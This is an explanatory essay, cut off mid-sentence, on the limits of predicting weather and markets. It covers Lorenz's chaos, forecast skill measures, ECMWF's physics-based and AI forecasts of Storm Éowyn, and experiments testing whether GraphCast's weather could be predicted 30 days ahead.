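# How far weather and markets can be predicted from their past

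## What limits a forecast: chaos, competition and short records

Weather forecasters and market analysts both look for regularities in a system's past behavior and assume they will continue. How well this works depends on what they are trying to forecast. On a Monday, a forecaster can usually say that a weather front, the moving boundary between warm and cold air, will cross a country on Thursday, but nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular street at four o'clock that afternoon. Similarly, after a turbulent month in the stock market, an analyst can expect the next month to be turbulent too, but has almost no idea where prices will close tomorrow.

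The similarity between weather and market forecasts is partly misleading, because they fail for different reasons. Rain on one street is hard to forecast mainly because of chaos, which makes small errors in what forecasters know about today's air grow until they swamp the forecast. Tomorrow's closing price is hard to forecast mainly because of competition, since thousands of traders are also trying to forecast it and their buying and selling moves it. Both fields also have records that are too short, or too unlike the future, to learn from. People tend to call all of these problems "chaos", so they look for the wrong remedy. More accurate measurements help against chaos, but they don't stop traders from moving prices or make a short record longer.

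### Chaos in three equations

In mathematics, chaos is the behaviour of a system with fixed rules and no element of chance in which tiny differences in the starting state grow until forecasts are useless. *Introduction to chaos, predictability and ensemble forecasts*, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), gives an example that can be tried on a pocket calculator. It takes a number between −2 and 2, squares it, subtracts 2, and repeats these steps on each result. The same starting number always gives the same sequence, but sequences started from 0.4 and 0.4001 stay close for only about ten steps before they diverge.

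The standard example is older. In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963) the MIT meteorologist Edward Lorenz took a model of convection, the overturning of a fluid heated from below, and cut it down to three quantities. He let x measure how strongly the fluid overturns, with its sign giving the direction, and y the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid. His z measures how far the temperature profile from bottom to top departs from a straight line. They change according to these rules:

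dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Lorenz used the values 10, 28 and 8/3, which are still the usual choice. The 28 represents the strength of the heating. When this value is below about 24.74, the fluid can settle into steady overturning in one direction or the other. At 28 the two steady states still exist, at x = y = ±8.49 and z = 27, but even a tiny disturbance moves the fluid away from them.

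Lorenz started his equations from a state almost at rest and computed 6,000 steps of 0.01 time units each. The path spiralled outward around one steady state, crossed over, looped around the other once or several times and crossed back, at intervals with no visible order. He wanted the simplest system he could find that follows fixed rules and never repeats itself. He did not expect a real fluid under strong heating to follow such a path, because his equations left out nearly all of its detail.

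The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, is the average rate at which very small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system. It can be estimated by running the equations twice from starting points a tiny distance apart and plotting the logarithm of the gap between the two paths against time. The slope of the straight part is λ. For Lorenz's system, Magri, Novoa and Özalp (2026), in *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data*, get 0.929 by averaging ten such runs and 0.905 from a more careful calculation. *Machine-Precision Prediction of Low-Dimensional Chaotic Systems from Noise-Free Data* (2025) gives 0.9064, so λ is about 0.91 for this system.

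An error doubles in size in ln 2 divided by λ, or about 0.77 time units. One loop around a steady state takes about as long. In *Bounding averages rigorously using semidefinite programming*, Goluskin (2016) followed a single path for ten million time units and counted more than 13 million loops. So an error roughly doubles with every loop.

A formula for the forecast horizon follows in two lines. Call the error in the starting state δ, and the largest error a forecaster can live with Δ. While errors are small, an error of δ becomes δe^(λt) after a time t. The forecast stops being useful at the time T when that error reaches Δ:

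δe^(λT) = Δ

Divide by δ, take logarithms, and

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues derive the same formula in *Predictability* and point out that T depends only weakly on either error. If the tolerable error is 10, a starting error of 0.001 gives a horizon of about 10 time units, and a starting error of 0.000001 gives about 18. Measuring the starting state a thousand times better adds under 8 time units because the error needs only about ten doublings to grow a thousandfold, and each doubling takes 0.77 time units. To extend the horizon from 10 time units to 20, a forecaster would have to measure ten thousand times better.

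These figures are rough, because exponential growth holds only while the error is small, and 10 is a generous tolerance in a system where x varies over a range of about 40. Still, each equal extension of the forecast horizon requires multiplying the initial precision by the same factor.

In Lorenz's system, a forecaster with good enough measurements could, in principle, forecast any distance ahead. The Oxford climate physicist Tim Palmer suggests in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (2024) that this may not be true of the atmosphere, because errors in the smallest eddies spread up to the largest storms. Meteorologists define the predictability limit as the lead time (how far ahead a forecast is for) beyond which a forecast is no better than a simple guess. They call the limit practical if it holds with present tools and intrinsic if it holds with any tools at all.

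### What chaos leaves intact

Much about Lorenz's system, including its range of motion, stays predictable after the path itself can no longer be predicted. Lorenz showed that every path enters a bounded region and stays there, because far from the centre dissipation weakens the motion faster than heating strengthens it. Inside that region, a small cloud of starting states stretches in one direction and collapses much faster in another. Lorenz calculated that its volume falls to 0.00007 of the original in a single loop. All paths therefore settle onto a thin set of surfaces shaped like two wings, known as the attractor. The highest z in his run was 48.3. A forecast that the state will be somewhere on the wings, with z between 0 and about 50, is imprecise but holds at any lead time.

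Long-run averages also hold, and some follow from the equations without solving them. If a quantity stays within bounds, its rate of change must average zero over a long time. For x², this and the first equation imply that the average of xy equals the average of x². For z, this and the third equation imply that the average of xy equals 8/3 times the average of z. Every path obeys these relations, however it starts. Goluskin notes that x and y average zero on chaotic paths, that earlier work proved an upper limit of 27 on the average of z, and that all chaotic paths share the same averages. Magri and colleagues note that when the same simulation of a turbulent fluid is run on two different numbers of processors, the details are completely different after a few time steps, but the statistics agree.

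Lorenz's chaotic system still has a regularity that is especially interesting for anyone who forecasts from data. He listed every peak of z in his run and plotted each one against the next. The points fell on a single sharp curve with two branches, so each peak determines the one that follows. A peak just below about 38.5 leads to a very high one, and a peak above that value means the path is about to switch wings. In his table, a peak of 45.0 is followed by eight peaks on one wing: 32.4, 32.9, 33.4, 34.1, 34.9, 36.0, 37.6 and 40.6. The last of these is above 38.5, and the path then switches. Lorenz remarked that someone who didn't know the equations could build a forecasting scheme from this plot and a drawing of the path. The plot gives the coming peaks, and the drawing fills in the values between them.

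The scheme can predict the next peak but not the twentieth. The curve is steeper than 45 degrees everywhere, so any error in one peak is larger in the next. Lorenz simplified the curve to a rule for numbers between 0 and 1: double any number below a half, and for any number above a half, double it and subtract the result from 2. Under this rule, an error of 0.001 becomes 0.002 after one peak and can reach a quarter of the range after eight.

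The statistician Leonard Smith warns in *Predictability and Chaos* (2003) that the average exponent does not measure predictability on a given day. He invents a system in which errors halve nine times out of ten and grow about half a millionfold on the tenth. It has the same exponent as a system in which errors double at every step, even though its errors shrink at most steps. The exponent also describes infinitely small errors over an infinitely long time, while forecasters work with finite errors over finite times.

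Lorenz's own system is uneven in the same way. Smith mapped how long errors take to double across the two wings and found values from less than one time unit to more than seven, in orderly bands, with a region in which every error shrinks. He then followed an ensemble of 512 starting states, all compatible with the same imperfect observations. An ensemble is a set of forecasts run from slightly different starting states or models, and its spread gives probabilities. Smith's ensemble widened at first, then contracted, so a forecast for time 0.4 was more reliable than one for time 0.2. By time 0.7 a few members had crossed to the other wing. Because the unevenness is orderly, forecasters can hope to know in advance which days will be easier to predict, which they could not learn from the exponent alone.

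### Patterns and particulars

A forecast of the range, the averages or the next peak gives less detail than a forecast of the full path. The level of description is how much detail a forecast gives, from a yearly average down to the path of one storm or one share price. Coarse-graining means describing a system in less detail, by keeping averages over space, time or variables and dropping the rest. Lorenz opened his 1963 paper by noting that the statistics of turbulence often behave in an orderly way when the details do not. He added that weather forecasters must still predict the details, because the weather is made up of the large eddies.

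Errors also tend to grow more slowly at coarse levels. According to Palmer, Lorenz estimated in 1972 that errors in the position and strength of a low-pressure system double about every three days, and errors in its individual clouds sooner. *Predictability in the large* replaces the single exponent for error growth with one that depends on the size of the error. In strong turbulence, this exponent is inversely proportional to the square of the error's size, so an error ten times larger grows at a hundredth of the rate. The support comes from simplified computer models, and the effect would be very hard to see in experimental data, according to the paper.

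Averaging does not always make a quantity predictable, however. A stock index averages hundreds of companies, yet whether it will rise or fall tomorrow is still almost as hard to predict as a coin toss. A coarse quantity is predictable only if something holds it steady, as dissipation does for the wings of Lorenz's attractor.

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in "The Theory of Complex Phenomena" (1964), and again in his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), that most physical sciences deal with few enough variables to predict particular events precisely, but economics does not. Economists cannot forecast a particular price or wage, but they can make "pattern predictions" about the general features of an outcome. Hayek compared this to watching a ball game between players of about equal skill. Somebody who knew the state of each player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles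 at every moment could probably predict the result, but nobody can collect those facts. A spectator who knows the rules of various games can still soon tell which one is being played, and what kinds of moves to expect or rule out. Hayek insisted that such forecasts are scientific because events can prove them wrong.

His obstacle differs from chaos because it would remain even if small errors never grew. The ball game is hard to predict because the relevant facts are so numerous and are spread among many people. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, a later study of his method, distinguishes this shortage of data from a shortage of theory, in which a model may be so incomplete that no amount of data would yield a precise forecast. Weather models are also incomplete to some degree. When Smith wrote, their grids had a spacing of tens of kilometres at best, so a model represented many different atmospheres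 identically, even though they had different futures.

Hayek also argued that statistics can stand in for facts about each molecule in a gas, but not for facts about each element of a market, because the market's outcome depends on how its elements connect. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of particular prices, but it goes too far as a general rule about markets. Analysts do forecast volatility, the typical size of price changes in either direction, from past price changes alone, without facts about individual traders.

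### Competition and short records

Competition undermines a market forecast because people act on it. Suppose past prices showed reliably that a share trading at 100 today would trade at 110 on Friday. Everyone who noticed would buy now, until the price was near 110. The rise would happen today, and the pattern would be gone by Friday. Hayek praised the market for combining information that no single person holds, and a market that does this quickly leaves little of that information for anyone to profit from. The efficient-market hypothesis is a strong version of this idea. Weather forecasts don't have this problem, because predicting rain does not change whether it rains. Competition wears away patterns that tell traders what to buy or sell. A forecast that next month will be volatile does not, by itself, tell them whether to buy or sell shares, so that kind of pattern can last.

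The remaining obstacle is that records are short. Lorenz's system comes back close to its earlier states quickly, so 60 time units of data were enough to reveal the rule for its peaks. For the atmosphere, Lorenz asked whether there had ever been two "analogues", states so alike that the differences could be errors of observation. He wrote that if all other methods fail, we can wait for one, but Smith reports an estimate that the wait for the whole global atmosphere would be longer than the expected lifetime of the universe. Forecasters therefore cannot rely on finding a past match. Rare events pose a similar problem over shorter periods. A flood with a 1 in 100 chance each year has about a 60 percent chance of not appearing in a given 50-year record, which would leave an engineer with only that record no such flood to measure. A long record may also describe conditions that have since changed,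 as share prices from when brokers traded by shouting describe a market that no longer exists. Filling these gaps takes more years of data, or a trustworthy physical model that can generate the missing cases, rather than more precise instruments.

### How to judge a forecast

Forecasters score a forecast against a simple baseline that it should beat. If July afternoons in a town average 24°C, the baseline can be a forecast of 24°C for every July afternoon. Meteorologists call this kind of baseline climatology. For share returns, the usual baseline is the historical average return.

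A forecast's skill is how much better it is than a baseline. Suppose the baseline is to forecast 24 degrees every day, which misses by 4 degrees on average, while a meteorologist's three-day forecasts miss by 1 degree on average. The skill is one minus the ratio of the misses, or 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. If the meteorologist's two-week forecasts also miss by 4 degrees on average, their skill is zero, and they have reached their predictability limit.

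Average error can be a poor measure of a forecast, though. By time 2.7 in Smith's Lorenz ensemble, the members had split between the two wings, so the forecast with the smallest average squared error was the midpoint, near x = 0, where the system had no chance of being at that moment. Tuning a model to minimise squared error would push it towards such impossible forecasts.

R² is the share of variation in an outcome that a forecast accounts for. It is skill measured in squared errors, with the average outcome as the baseline. If an index's monthly return typically strays 4 percentage points from its average, a rule that forecasts it with an R² of 1 percent cuts the typical miss from 4 points to 3.98. Nobody would notice the difference in any one month, and whether it is worth anything depends on how often and how cheaply an investor can use the rule.

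Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a meteorologist gives a 30 percent chance of rain on a hundred different days, it should rain on about thirty of them. A good forecast needs calibration, but calibration is far from sufficient. Where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but has no skill.

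Ensembles allow a similar quick check. If the N members are drawn from a perfect model and perfect starting states, the real outcome should fall outside the ensemble's range with probability 2/(N + 1), or about 4 percent for 50 members. If it falls outside on 15 days in 100, the ensemble is too narrow and its probabilities are too confident.

Out-of-sample testing means trying a forecasting rule on data not used to build it. Suppose an analyst invents 1,000 rules for guessing whether the stock market will rise in a given year, each no better than a coin toss, and checks them against the past ten years. Each rule has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten years right, so the analyst should expect to find about one with a perfect record. In an out-of-sample test over the next ten years, that rule will be right about five times.

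## Fronts and storms: forecasts up to two weeks ahead

A mid-latitude storm is an area of low pressure, often 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres across, that forms where cold polar air lies next to warm subtropical air. It draws its energy from the temperature contrast, as warm air rises and cold air slides in beneath it. The resulting winds wrap the boundary between the two, called a front, around the storm's centre. A front can be more than a thousand kilometres long, but the temperature change across it may take place within a hundred. The jet stream, a belt of fast westerly wind high above, carries the storm east.

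These storms last for days because the Earth rotates. Rotation deflects the wind so that it circles the low instead of flowing straight in and filling it, and only friction near the ground lets some air leak inwards. Rotation does not sustain a rain cloud in this way. The time the wind takes to cross a feature is a rough guide to how long it lasts. At 20 metres per second, air needs about 14 hours to cross a storm 1,000 kilometres wide. At 10 metres per second, it crosses a 10-kilometre cloud in 17 minutes. Errors grow at a similar pace, so forecasters can predict individual showers only hours ahead but the storm that contains them a week or more ahead.

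Even then, the timing is inexact. Suppose a front moves at 40 km/h and a forecaster's estimate of its speed is 5 percent off. In three days the front travels 2,880 kilometres, so its forecast position is off by 144 kilometres and its arrival time by about three and a half hours. That is still accurate enough to forecast the day it arrives.

### From observations to an ensemble

A physics-based forecast begins with observations from satellites, balloons, aircraft, ships and ground stations. These leave large gaps, so forecasters blend them with a forecast made a few hours earlier. Take a single temperature. The earlier forecast gives 10°C, with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a thermometer reads 13°C, with a typical error of 1 degree. The best blend weights each value by one over its squared error, which gives weights of 1/4 and 1:

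(10 × 1/4 + 13 × 1) / (1/4 + 1) = 12.4°C

The blend's typical error is 0.9 degrees, smaller than that of either source. ECMWF solves a much larger version of this problem for the whole globe. Since 1997 it has searched for the starting state that brings its model closest to all the observations made over several hours when the model is run forward through those hours.

The model then applies the laws of motion, heat, mass and moisture to the air in each box of a grid and moves forward a few minutes at a time. In ECMWF's physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), the boxes are 9 kilometres wide and the forecast runs for 15 days. The model uses approximate formulas for clouds and gusts smaller than a box.

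ECMWF also runs an ensemble of 50 further forecasts, with varied starting states and random changes to the approximate formulas. If the ensemble is well tuned, the typical error of its average matches the spread of its members. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, found a very good match for the large-scale flow about 5.5 kilometres up. For temperature about 1.5 kilometres up, the spread was too small, and more so than in earlier years. One day ahead, the spread follows changes in error from day to day and place to place only moderately well. By six days ahead it generally follows them, so forecasters can often tell beforehand which week's forecast to trust.

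Forecasts have improved slowly but steadily. Haiden (2026), in *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS*, reports that the error in ECMWF's five-day forecasts of temperature 1.5 kilometres up has fallen by 40 percent since 1985. Near the ground, where hills, snow and still night air make temperature harder to forecast, five-day errors have fallen by 25 percent in 30 years. Haiden and colleagues found that the share of ensemble forecasts with a temperature error of more than about 5 degrees fell from about 7 percent to 3 percent in 20 years. Accuracy still varies by place. For five-day forecasts in 2025, Haiden found a typical error of 2.7 degrees in the US Midwest and 4.7 degrees in Siberia, although temperatures in Siberia vary only a fifth more.

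Meteorologists use the anomaly correlation to measure how far ahead these forecasts remain useful. They subtract the seasonal average from both the forecast map and the map of what happened, then correlate what is left. A perfect forecast scores 1, and the usual threshold for a useful one is 0.6. If forecast weather is as variable as real weather, a forecast with correlation r has 2(1 − r) times the squared error of predicting the seasonal average. Its squared error is therefore only 20 percent lower at r = 0.6, and the same at r = 0.5. According to ECMWF, its single unperturbed forecast typically falls to 0.6 around day 8 or 9, and the ensemble average around day 10. The average lasts longer because it smooths out the details on which the members disagree.

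### Storm Éowyn, from ten days to one

Storm Éowyn reached the west coast of Ireland early on 24 January 2025. At Mace Head in County Galway, the wind averaged 142 km/h over ten minutes and gusted to 184 km/h, both records for Ireland. In the Republic, 768,000 customers lost power. Hauser (2026) ranks the storm's deepening among the fastest ever observed for a storm of this kind.

The UK's Met Office first raised the prospect of stormy weather on 15 January, nine days before Storm Éowyn, when its online ten-day outlook mentioned that the second half of the following week might be wet and windy, according to the Met Office's *A look back on Storm Éowyn*. Seven days ahead, forecasters still had no more detail than that.

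A signal for the storm began to appear in ECMWF's ensemble on 18 January. *Forecasts for Storm Éowyn*, by Magnusson, Duffy and Creagh, tracks it with an index that compares the ensemble's winds with those the model usually produces at that time of year. Values near 1 mean the winds are close to the extreme. Five days ahead, the index gave an early warning for most of Ireland, but its peak lay south of where the strongest winds later struck. The next day the Met Office issued its first wind warning, for western Scotland and Northern Ireland, and its presenters showed several possible tracks.

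Three days ahead, the index was about 0.9 over large parts of Ireland. Half the ensemble members had gusts at Mace Head stronger than any in the model's own record for the season. The Met Office named the storm that day, before it formed over the western Atlantic on 22 January. Forecasters had therefore based their warning on the large-scale flow that would produce it.

One day ahead, the position was right and the forecasts differed in their details. Magnusson and colleagues compared two forecasts run 30 hours before the storm lay off the Irish coast, one from the physics-based IFS and one from the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), ECMWF's AI model:

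| | Lowest pressure | Strongest sustained wind |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's estimate at the time | 941 hPa | 137 km/h |
| Physics-based forecast | 940 hPa | 158 km/h |
| AI forecast | 935 hPa | 108 km/h |

The AI forecast had a deeper storm with much weaker winds. The worst winds probably came from a sting jet, a narrow stream of very fast air. According to the Met Office, sting jets are usually about 30 miles (50 kilometres) wide and last three to four hours. The AI model's grid boxes are 31 kilometres wide, so a jet of that width would span fewer than two of them, compared with five or six in the physics-based model. The error in the physics-based figure is unknown because no buoy lay near the strongest winds. At Mace Head, the physics-based forecast and many members of its ensemble got the strength and timing of the peak about right. But a few members had far stronger sustained winds, above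 180 km/h in the most extreme one. ECMWF later traced such extremes largely to the random changes it makes to the model's treatment of surface friction.

The forecasts for Éowyn became more specific as the storm approached. Nine days ahead, forecasters expected an unsettled week. Five days ahead they could identify a country under threat, three days ahead a probable record gust, and one day ahead the hour and place. These forecasts succeeded, but one success cannot show how often such forecasts fail. Averages over many days show that better.

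### Forecasting from history alone

The oldest alternative to this method uses no physics. A forecaster searches the archive for the past day whose weather most resembles today's and predicts that the weather will develop as it did then. Lorenz tried this in 1969 with five years of twice-daily maps of the Northern Hemisphere at three heights. He found "numerous mediocre analogues but no truly good ones", as *Probability distributions for analog-to-target distances* (2021) recounts. *The Role of Data in Model Building and Prediction* (2018) quotes his earlier judgement that the recorded history of the atmosphere would probably contain no good match.

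Close matches in the atmosphere are rare because many independent quantities have to match at once. In a chaotic system, the average wait for a state to come back within a distance ε of its present value grows roughly as (1/ε)^D, where D is the number of dimensions in which the system really varies. For Lorenz's three equations D is about 2, so a match twice as close takes about four times as much data. If D were 30, it would take a billion times as much. The atmosphere over a hemisphere varies in many dimensions, and in 1994 the meteorologist Huug van den Dool calculated that it would take about 10^30 years to find two flow patterns that agree to within observational error. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren't the Key to Predicting the Current Case* cites this figure to explain why look-alikes also make poor guides to El Niño.

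Forecasters can find good matches after a much shorter wait if they look only at a small region, or at two or three broad patterns, because D is then small. *Probability distributions for analog-to-target distances* notes that forecasters who use the method now routinely reduce the number of dimensions before they search.

### Forty years instead of 10^30

AI weather models also forecast from past weather, and with about 40 years of it they now rival and often beat physics-based models. Developers train them on a reanalysis, usually ECMWF's ERA5, which reconstructs past weather by blending observations with a physical model. Each AI model is a neural network, a large formula with millions of adjustable numbers. It takes the current state of the atmosphere, and often the state six hours earlier, and calculates the state six hours ahead. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers to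 reduce the gap between the model's output and the reanalysis. To forecast ten days ahead, the program runs the model 40 times, feeding each output back in as the next input. ECMWF (2026) describes its AIFS model in these terms.

Van den Dool's estimate applies to searching for analogues, so it doesn't rule out training a neural network on forty years of data, which hold only about 58,000 six-hour steps. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that searching for analogues amounts to copying the nearest past example, a method that needs vastly more data with each added dimension. A neural network fits a smooth rule to all the examples together. It can also apply what it has fitted in one region to another, so a storm off Japan helps it forecast a storm off Ireland.

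The network's short time step of six hours probably matters as well. Even a jet stream wind of 50 metres per second moves air only about 1,100 kilometres in that time, so the weather over Ireland this evening depends mostly on the air within that distance this afternoon. The network can therefore learn from regional patterns, for which good matches do exist, even if its training data contain no match for the state of the whole globe. Hassanzadeh and colleagues add another cause, which is that the training data are too coarse to include the small features whose errors grow fastest. Researchers don't yet know how much data a given accuracy requires.

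ECMWF put its AI model into regular service on 25 February 2025 and an ensemble version on 1 July. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, report that the AI model's errors several days ahead are typically 5 to 15 percent lower than those of the physics-based system. For rain, the gain is about 10 percent, or an extra half day to a day of warning. For the large-scale flow, Haiden and colleagues put the AI model's lead at about a third of a day, roughly the same as the lead of ECMWF's physics-based model over those of other centres. In Haiden's 2026 results, successive AI forecasts of temperature aloft for the same day also change back and forth about 20 percent less. In winter the AI ensemble typically makes 10 to 20 percent fewer large temperature errors outside the tropics.

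The AI model places tropical cyclones much better than the physics-based one but makes them too weak, and Haiden finds it worse in mountainous country. These weaknesses come partly from how developers train such models. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, explain that training on squared error rewards forecasting the average of all plausible futures. If a sharp front may lie in either of two places, a forecast that puts it in the wrong one is penalized twice, once where the front is missing and once where it is wrongly forecast. A blurred front between the two gets a smaller penalty. Newer models avoid much of this blurring by producing an ensemble of sharp forecasts and training on a score for the whole ensemble.

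These AI models also still depend on physics-based ones, which supply their training data and, in most cases, their starting states. When ECMWF changed its physics-based system in May 2026, it had to adapt its AI model to the altered starting states (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*). The AI models' lead tends to shrink unless they are retrained on recent data, and they can fall behind physics-based ones on weather more extreme than anything in their training data.

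### Where the two weeks came from

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces the two-week limit on weather prediction, often credited to Lorenz, to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. Errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the global atmosphere, and extrapolating from this gave a limit of about two weeks. At that rate an error grows about sevenfold in 14 days, so the limit holds if the starting error is about a seventh of the size that makes a forecast useless.

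Zhang and colleagues found in 2019 that cutting the starting error tenfold would extend skill in the mid-latitudes to about 15 days, only about five or six days beyond what ECMWF's forecasts now reach. The formula for the forecast horizon gives a gain of more than 16 days if errors double every five days whatever their size. Modern estimates are much lower because very small errors double much faster than in Charney's model, so most of the added precision is lost within the first few days.

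Falko Judt went further and removed model error. He took a model detailed enough to represent large thunderstorms, ran it twice from almost identical starting states, and measured how long the two runs took to become as different as the weather on two unrelated days. Experiments of this kind give about 17 days in the mid-latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. These figures assume a perfect model and almost perfect observations, so real forecasts should do worse. The model's atmosphere may also be more or less predictable than the real one.

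Less detailed forecasts remain skillful further ahead. Ensembles average away the unpredictable details and retain some skill in forecasting the large-scale flow to about 23 days. Haiden finds that ECMWF's index for unusually high temperatures still has a little skill in the fifth week, though its skill drops most sharply just after the second. The two-week limit therefore applies to day-to-day weather, such as which day a front will arrive, and even there it is an unproven estimate from models.

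### Thirty days with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim, at the University of Washington, asked whether any starting state exists from which a model could forecast the real weather for longer. They used GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI model, in a version with grid boxes one degree wide, or about 110 kilometres at the equator. A neural network lets a computer calculate how a small change in each of its inputs would change the error of a forecast many steps later. Vonich and Hakim used this to improve the starting state again and again:

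x(new) = x(old) − η × (slope of the error with respect to x)

Here x is the starting state, about 11 million numbers, and η is a small step size. The researchers began with ERA5's starting state, ran a two-day forecast, compared it with what had happened and adjusted x, repeating this up to 100 times. They then lengthened the forecast three days at a time, repeating the process at each length, until it reached 14 days.

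They did this for 732 forecasts, two for every day of 2020, none for dates in GraphCast's training data. At ten days the squared error was on average 86 percent lower than for the unadjusted forecasts, which reduces the typical error by a little over 60 percent. The squared error fell by at least 77 percent in every forecast. For 61 dates they extended the adjustment to 32 days. Those forecasts were about as accurate at 15 days as ordinary ones at 5. The anomaly correlation for the flow 5.5 kilometres up stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days and was statistically distinguishable from chance to 33 days. They found similar gains for 12 dates using a different reanalysis.

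None of these were forecasts in the ordinary sense, because the method requires data on the weather of the following weeks. Vonich and Hakim argue that if some starting state leads to an accurate 30-day forecast of the real atmosphere, the large-scale flow must be predictable for at least that long. They don't yet have a way to find such a state in advance.

The precision this requires may also be beyond any instrument. Small errors in GraphCast double about once a day, so a change that matters on day 32 may start out some four billion times smaller. This fits Vonich and Hakim's finding that with ordinary computer precision, about seven significant digits, the adjustments stopped helping beyond about two weeks. Longer runs needed numbers with about 16 digits, far more than any thermometer can provide.

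The more serious doubt is whether the adjustments corrected the starting state at all or instead compensated for faults in GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim gave the 732 adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei with a different design. If the adjusted states were simply more accurate, Pangu-Weather's forecasts should have improved about as much as GraphCast's. Their improvement peaked at 21 percent on day four, when GraphCast's was 62 percent. Part of the shortfall is technical, because Pangu-Weather takes in only one of the two adjusted time points and lacks some of the variables. Even so, much of the gain seems specific to GraphCast.

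Vonich and Hakim reply that the adjustments make physical sense. On average, the adjustments strengthen the tropical overturning circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Balloon measurements suggest that part of this circulation is too weak in ERA5. But when Vonich and Hakim added only the average adjustment to each starting state, the error fell by just 1 to 2 percent over 30 days. Nearly all of the 86 percent reduction came from changes specific to each date, and the average pattern gives little evidence about whether those changes were real.

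GraphCast also cannot represent individual clouds, because its grid boxes are 110 kilometres wide. Many meteorologists think errors in clouds set the two-week limit, so a model without clouds might appear predictable for longer than the atmosphere is. Vonich and Hakim answer that they scored their forecasts against the real weather of 2020, which includes the effects of clouds, so small errors may affect the large-scale flow less than the standard view holds. This answer holds only if the forecasts succeeded by getting the atmosphere right rather than by fitting 11 million adjustable numbers to a known result. There are only about 1.6 percent as many adjustable numbers as values in the 32 days of weather they have to reproduce. That limits the scope for such fitting but does not rule it out, because successive weather maps resemble one another closely and so contain far less independent information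 than their size suggests.

Vonich and Hakim tested this directly in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (November 2026). For each of 36 dates from 2017, they left the starting state alone and adjusted the model separately. Changing about 90,000 of GraphCast's parameters, a quarter of one percent of the total, cut the ten-day error by 86 percent, the same reduction they had found when adjusting the starting state. Either a wrong starting state or a wrong model could therefore explain the whole improvement. When they adjusted both together, they could make almost all of the correction in either one, and the forecasts stayed about equally good.

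To separate the two, they brought in Pangu-Weather as a referee. The computer kept a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both models. If it helped GraphCast alone, the computer discarded it and changed GraphCast's own numbers instead. In the first stage of the procedure, only 17 percent of the proposed changes passed. Here Vonich and Hakim measured the typical error in the large-scale flow over the first ten days:

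| Cut in error from the adjusted starting state alone | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Without the referee | 79% | 14% |
| With the referee | 31% | 21% |

The referee cut GraphCast's gain by more than half while Pangu-Weather's rose, which suggests that most of the original improvement compensated for faults in GraphCast. If the remaining changes are true corrections, better knowledge of the starting state could cut errors over the first ten days by a fifth or more, a larger gain than AI models have made over physics-based ones. But both models were trained on ERA5 and may share its faults, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that the corrections are real.

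In a last experiment, Vonich and Hakim let GraphCast's parameters change for each day of the forecast. This cut its error over ten days by 87 percent, more than any fixed correction had. But a model with that much freedom can follow a known sequence of weather without representing the atmosphere any better. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less sure that the 30-day result points to a longer intrinsic limit, because they cannot separate real correction from overfitting to the particular case. Checking the adjusted starting states against observations that ERA5 never used, and running them in more models, would help to settle this.

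## Thunderstorms: small errors that spread to large scales

A thunderstorm forms where warm, moist air near the ground lies beneath much colder air and something, often a front, pushes it upwards. As the air rises, its water vapour condenses and releases heat, which makes it rise faster. Storms that produce tornadoes usually also need winds that change sharply with height, which make the rising air rotate. The large-scale flow supplies these ingredients, so forecasters can anticipate dangerous days. In the United States, the Storm Prediction Center maps areas at risk of severe storms up to eight days ahead, but it cannot say which towns the storms will hit.

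Forecasters cannot issue a tornado warning for a particular town until the storm exists. They issue one when radar shows tight rotation or somebody reports a tornado. Over the past two decades, US tornado warnings have come on average roughly 8 to 14 minutes before the tornado, and about seven in ten have been false alarms. Forecasters could reduce false alarms by waiting for clearer rotation, but people would then have less time to reach shelter, and more tornadoes would arrive without warning.

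Moving the latest radar picture along with the wind predicts rain well for the next hour or so, but the method fails as old showers die and new ones form. Neural networks trained on radar archives do better because they also fit how showers grow and fade. A physics-based model that starts from detailed radar data can look further ahead, but the benefit of the radar data fades quickly. *Thunderstorms Do Not Get Butterflies* (Durran and Weyn, 2016) cites a 2013 evaluation of US thunderstorm forecasts in which, after a few hours, the radar data no longer helped with features smaller than 40 to 80 kilometres.

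The obvious remedy is to measure the small features better. In 1969 Lorenz argued that this can extend a forecast only so far.

### Why better measurement runs out

In Lorenz's 1963 system, better measurements can always extend a forecast, though each further extension requires still more precise measurements. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that for some fluids there is a time limit beyond which better measurements cannot extend a forecast. Two states of such a fluid that start almost alike become as different as two randomly chosen states within a certain time, and starting them closer together does not lengthen that time.

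His argument depends on the fluid having eddies of many sizes. Suppose a forecaster knows the wind perfectly except in the smallest eddies. The errors there soon saturate, meaning the forecast eddies resemble the real ones no more than random ones would. These errors then spread to eddies twice the size, which take longer to saturate before they contaminate the next size up, and so on until the error reaches the storms people care about.

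The time this takes at each size is roughly the time the wind needs to cross an eddy. Aircraft measurements imply that for features smaller than about 400 kilometres, the wind speed v in an eddy grows as the cube root of its size ℓ. The crossing time is therefore

ℓ/v ∝ ℓ^(2/3)

Halving the size multiplies the time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. If an error takes one day to saturate eddies 400 kilometres wide, it takes 15 hours at 200 kilometres. Adding up every size, however small, gives

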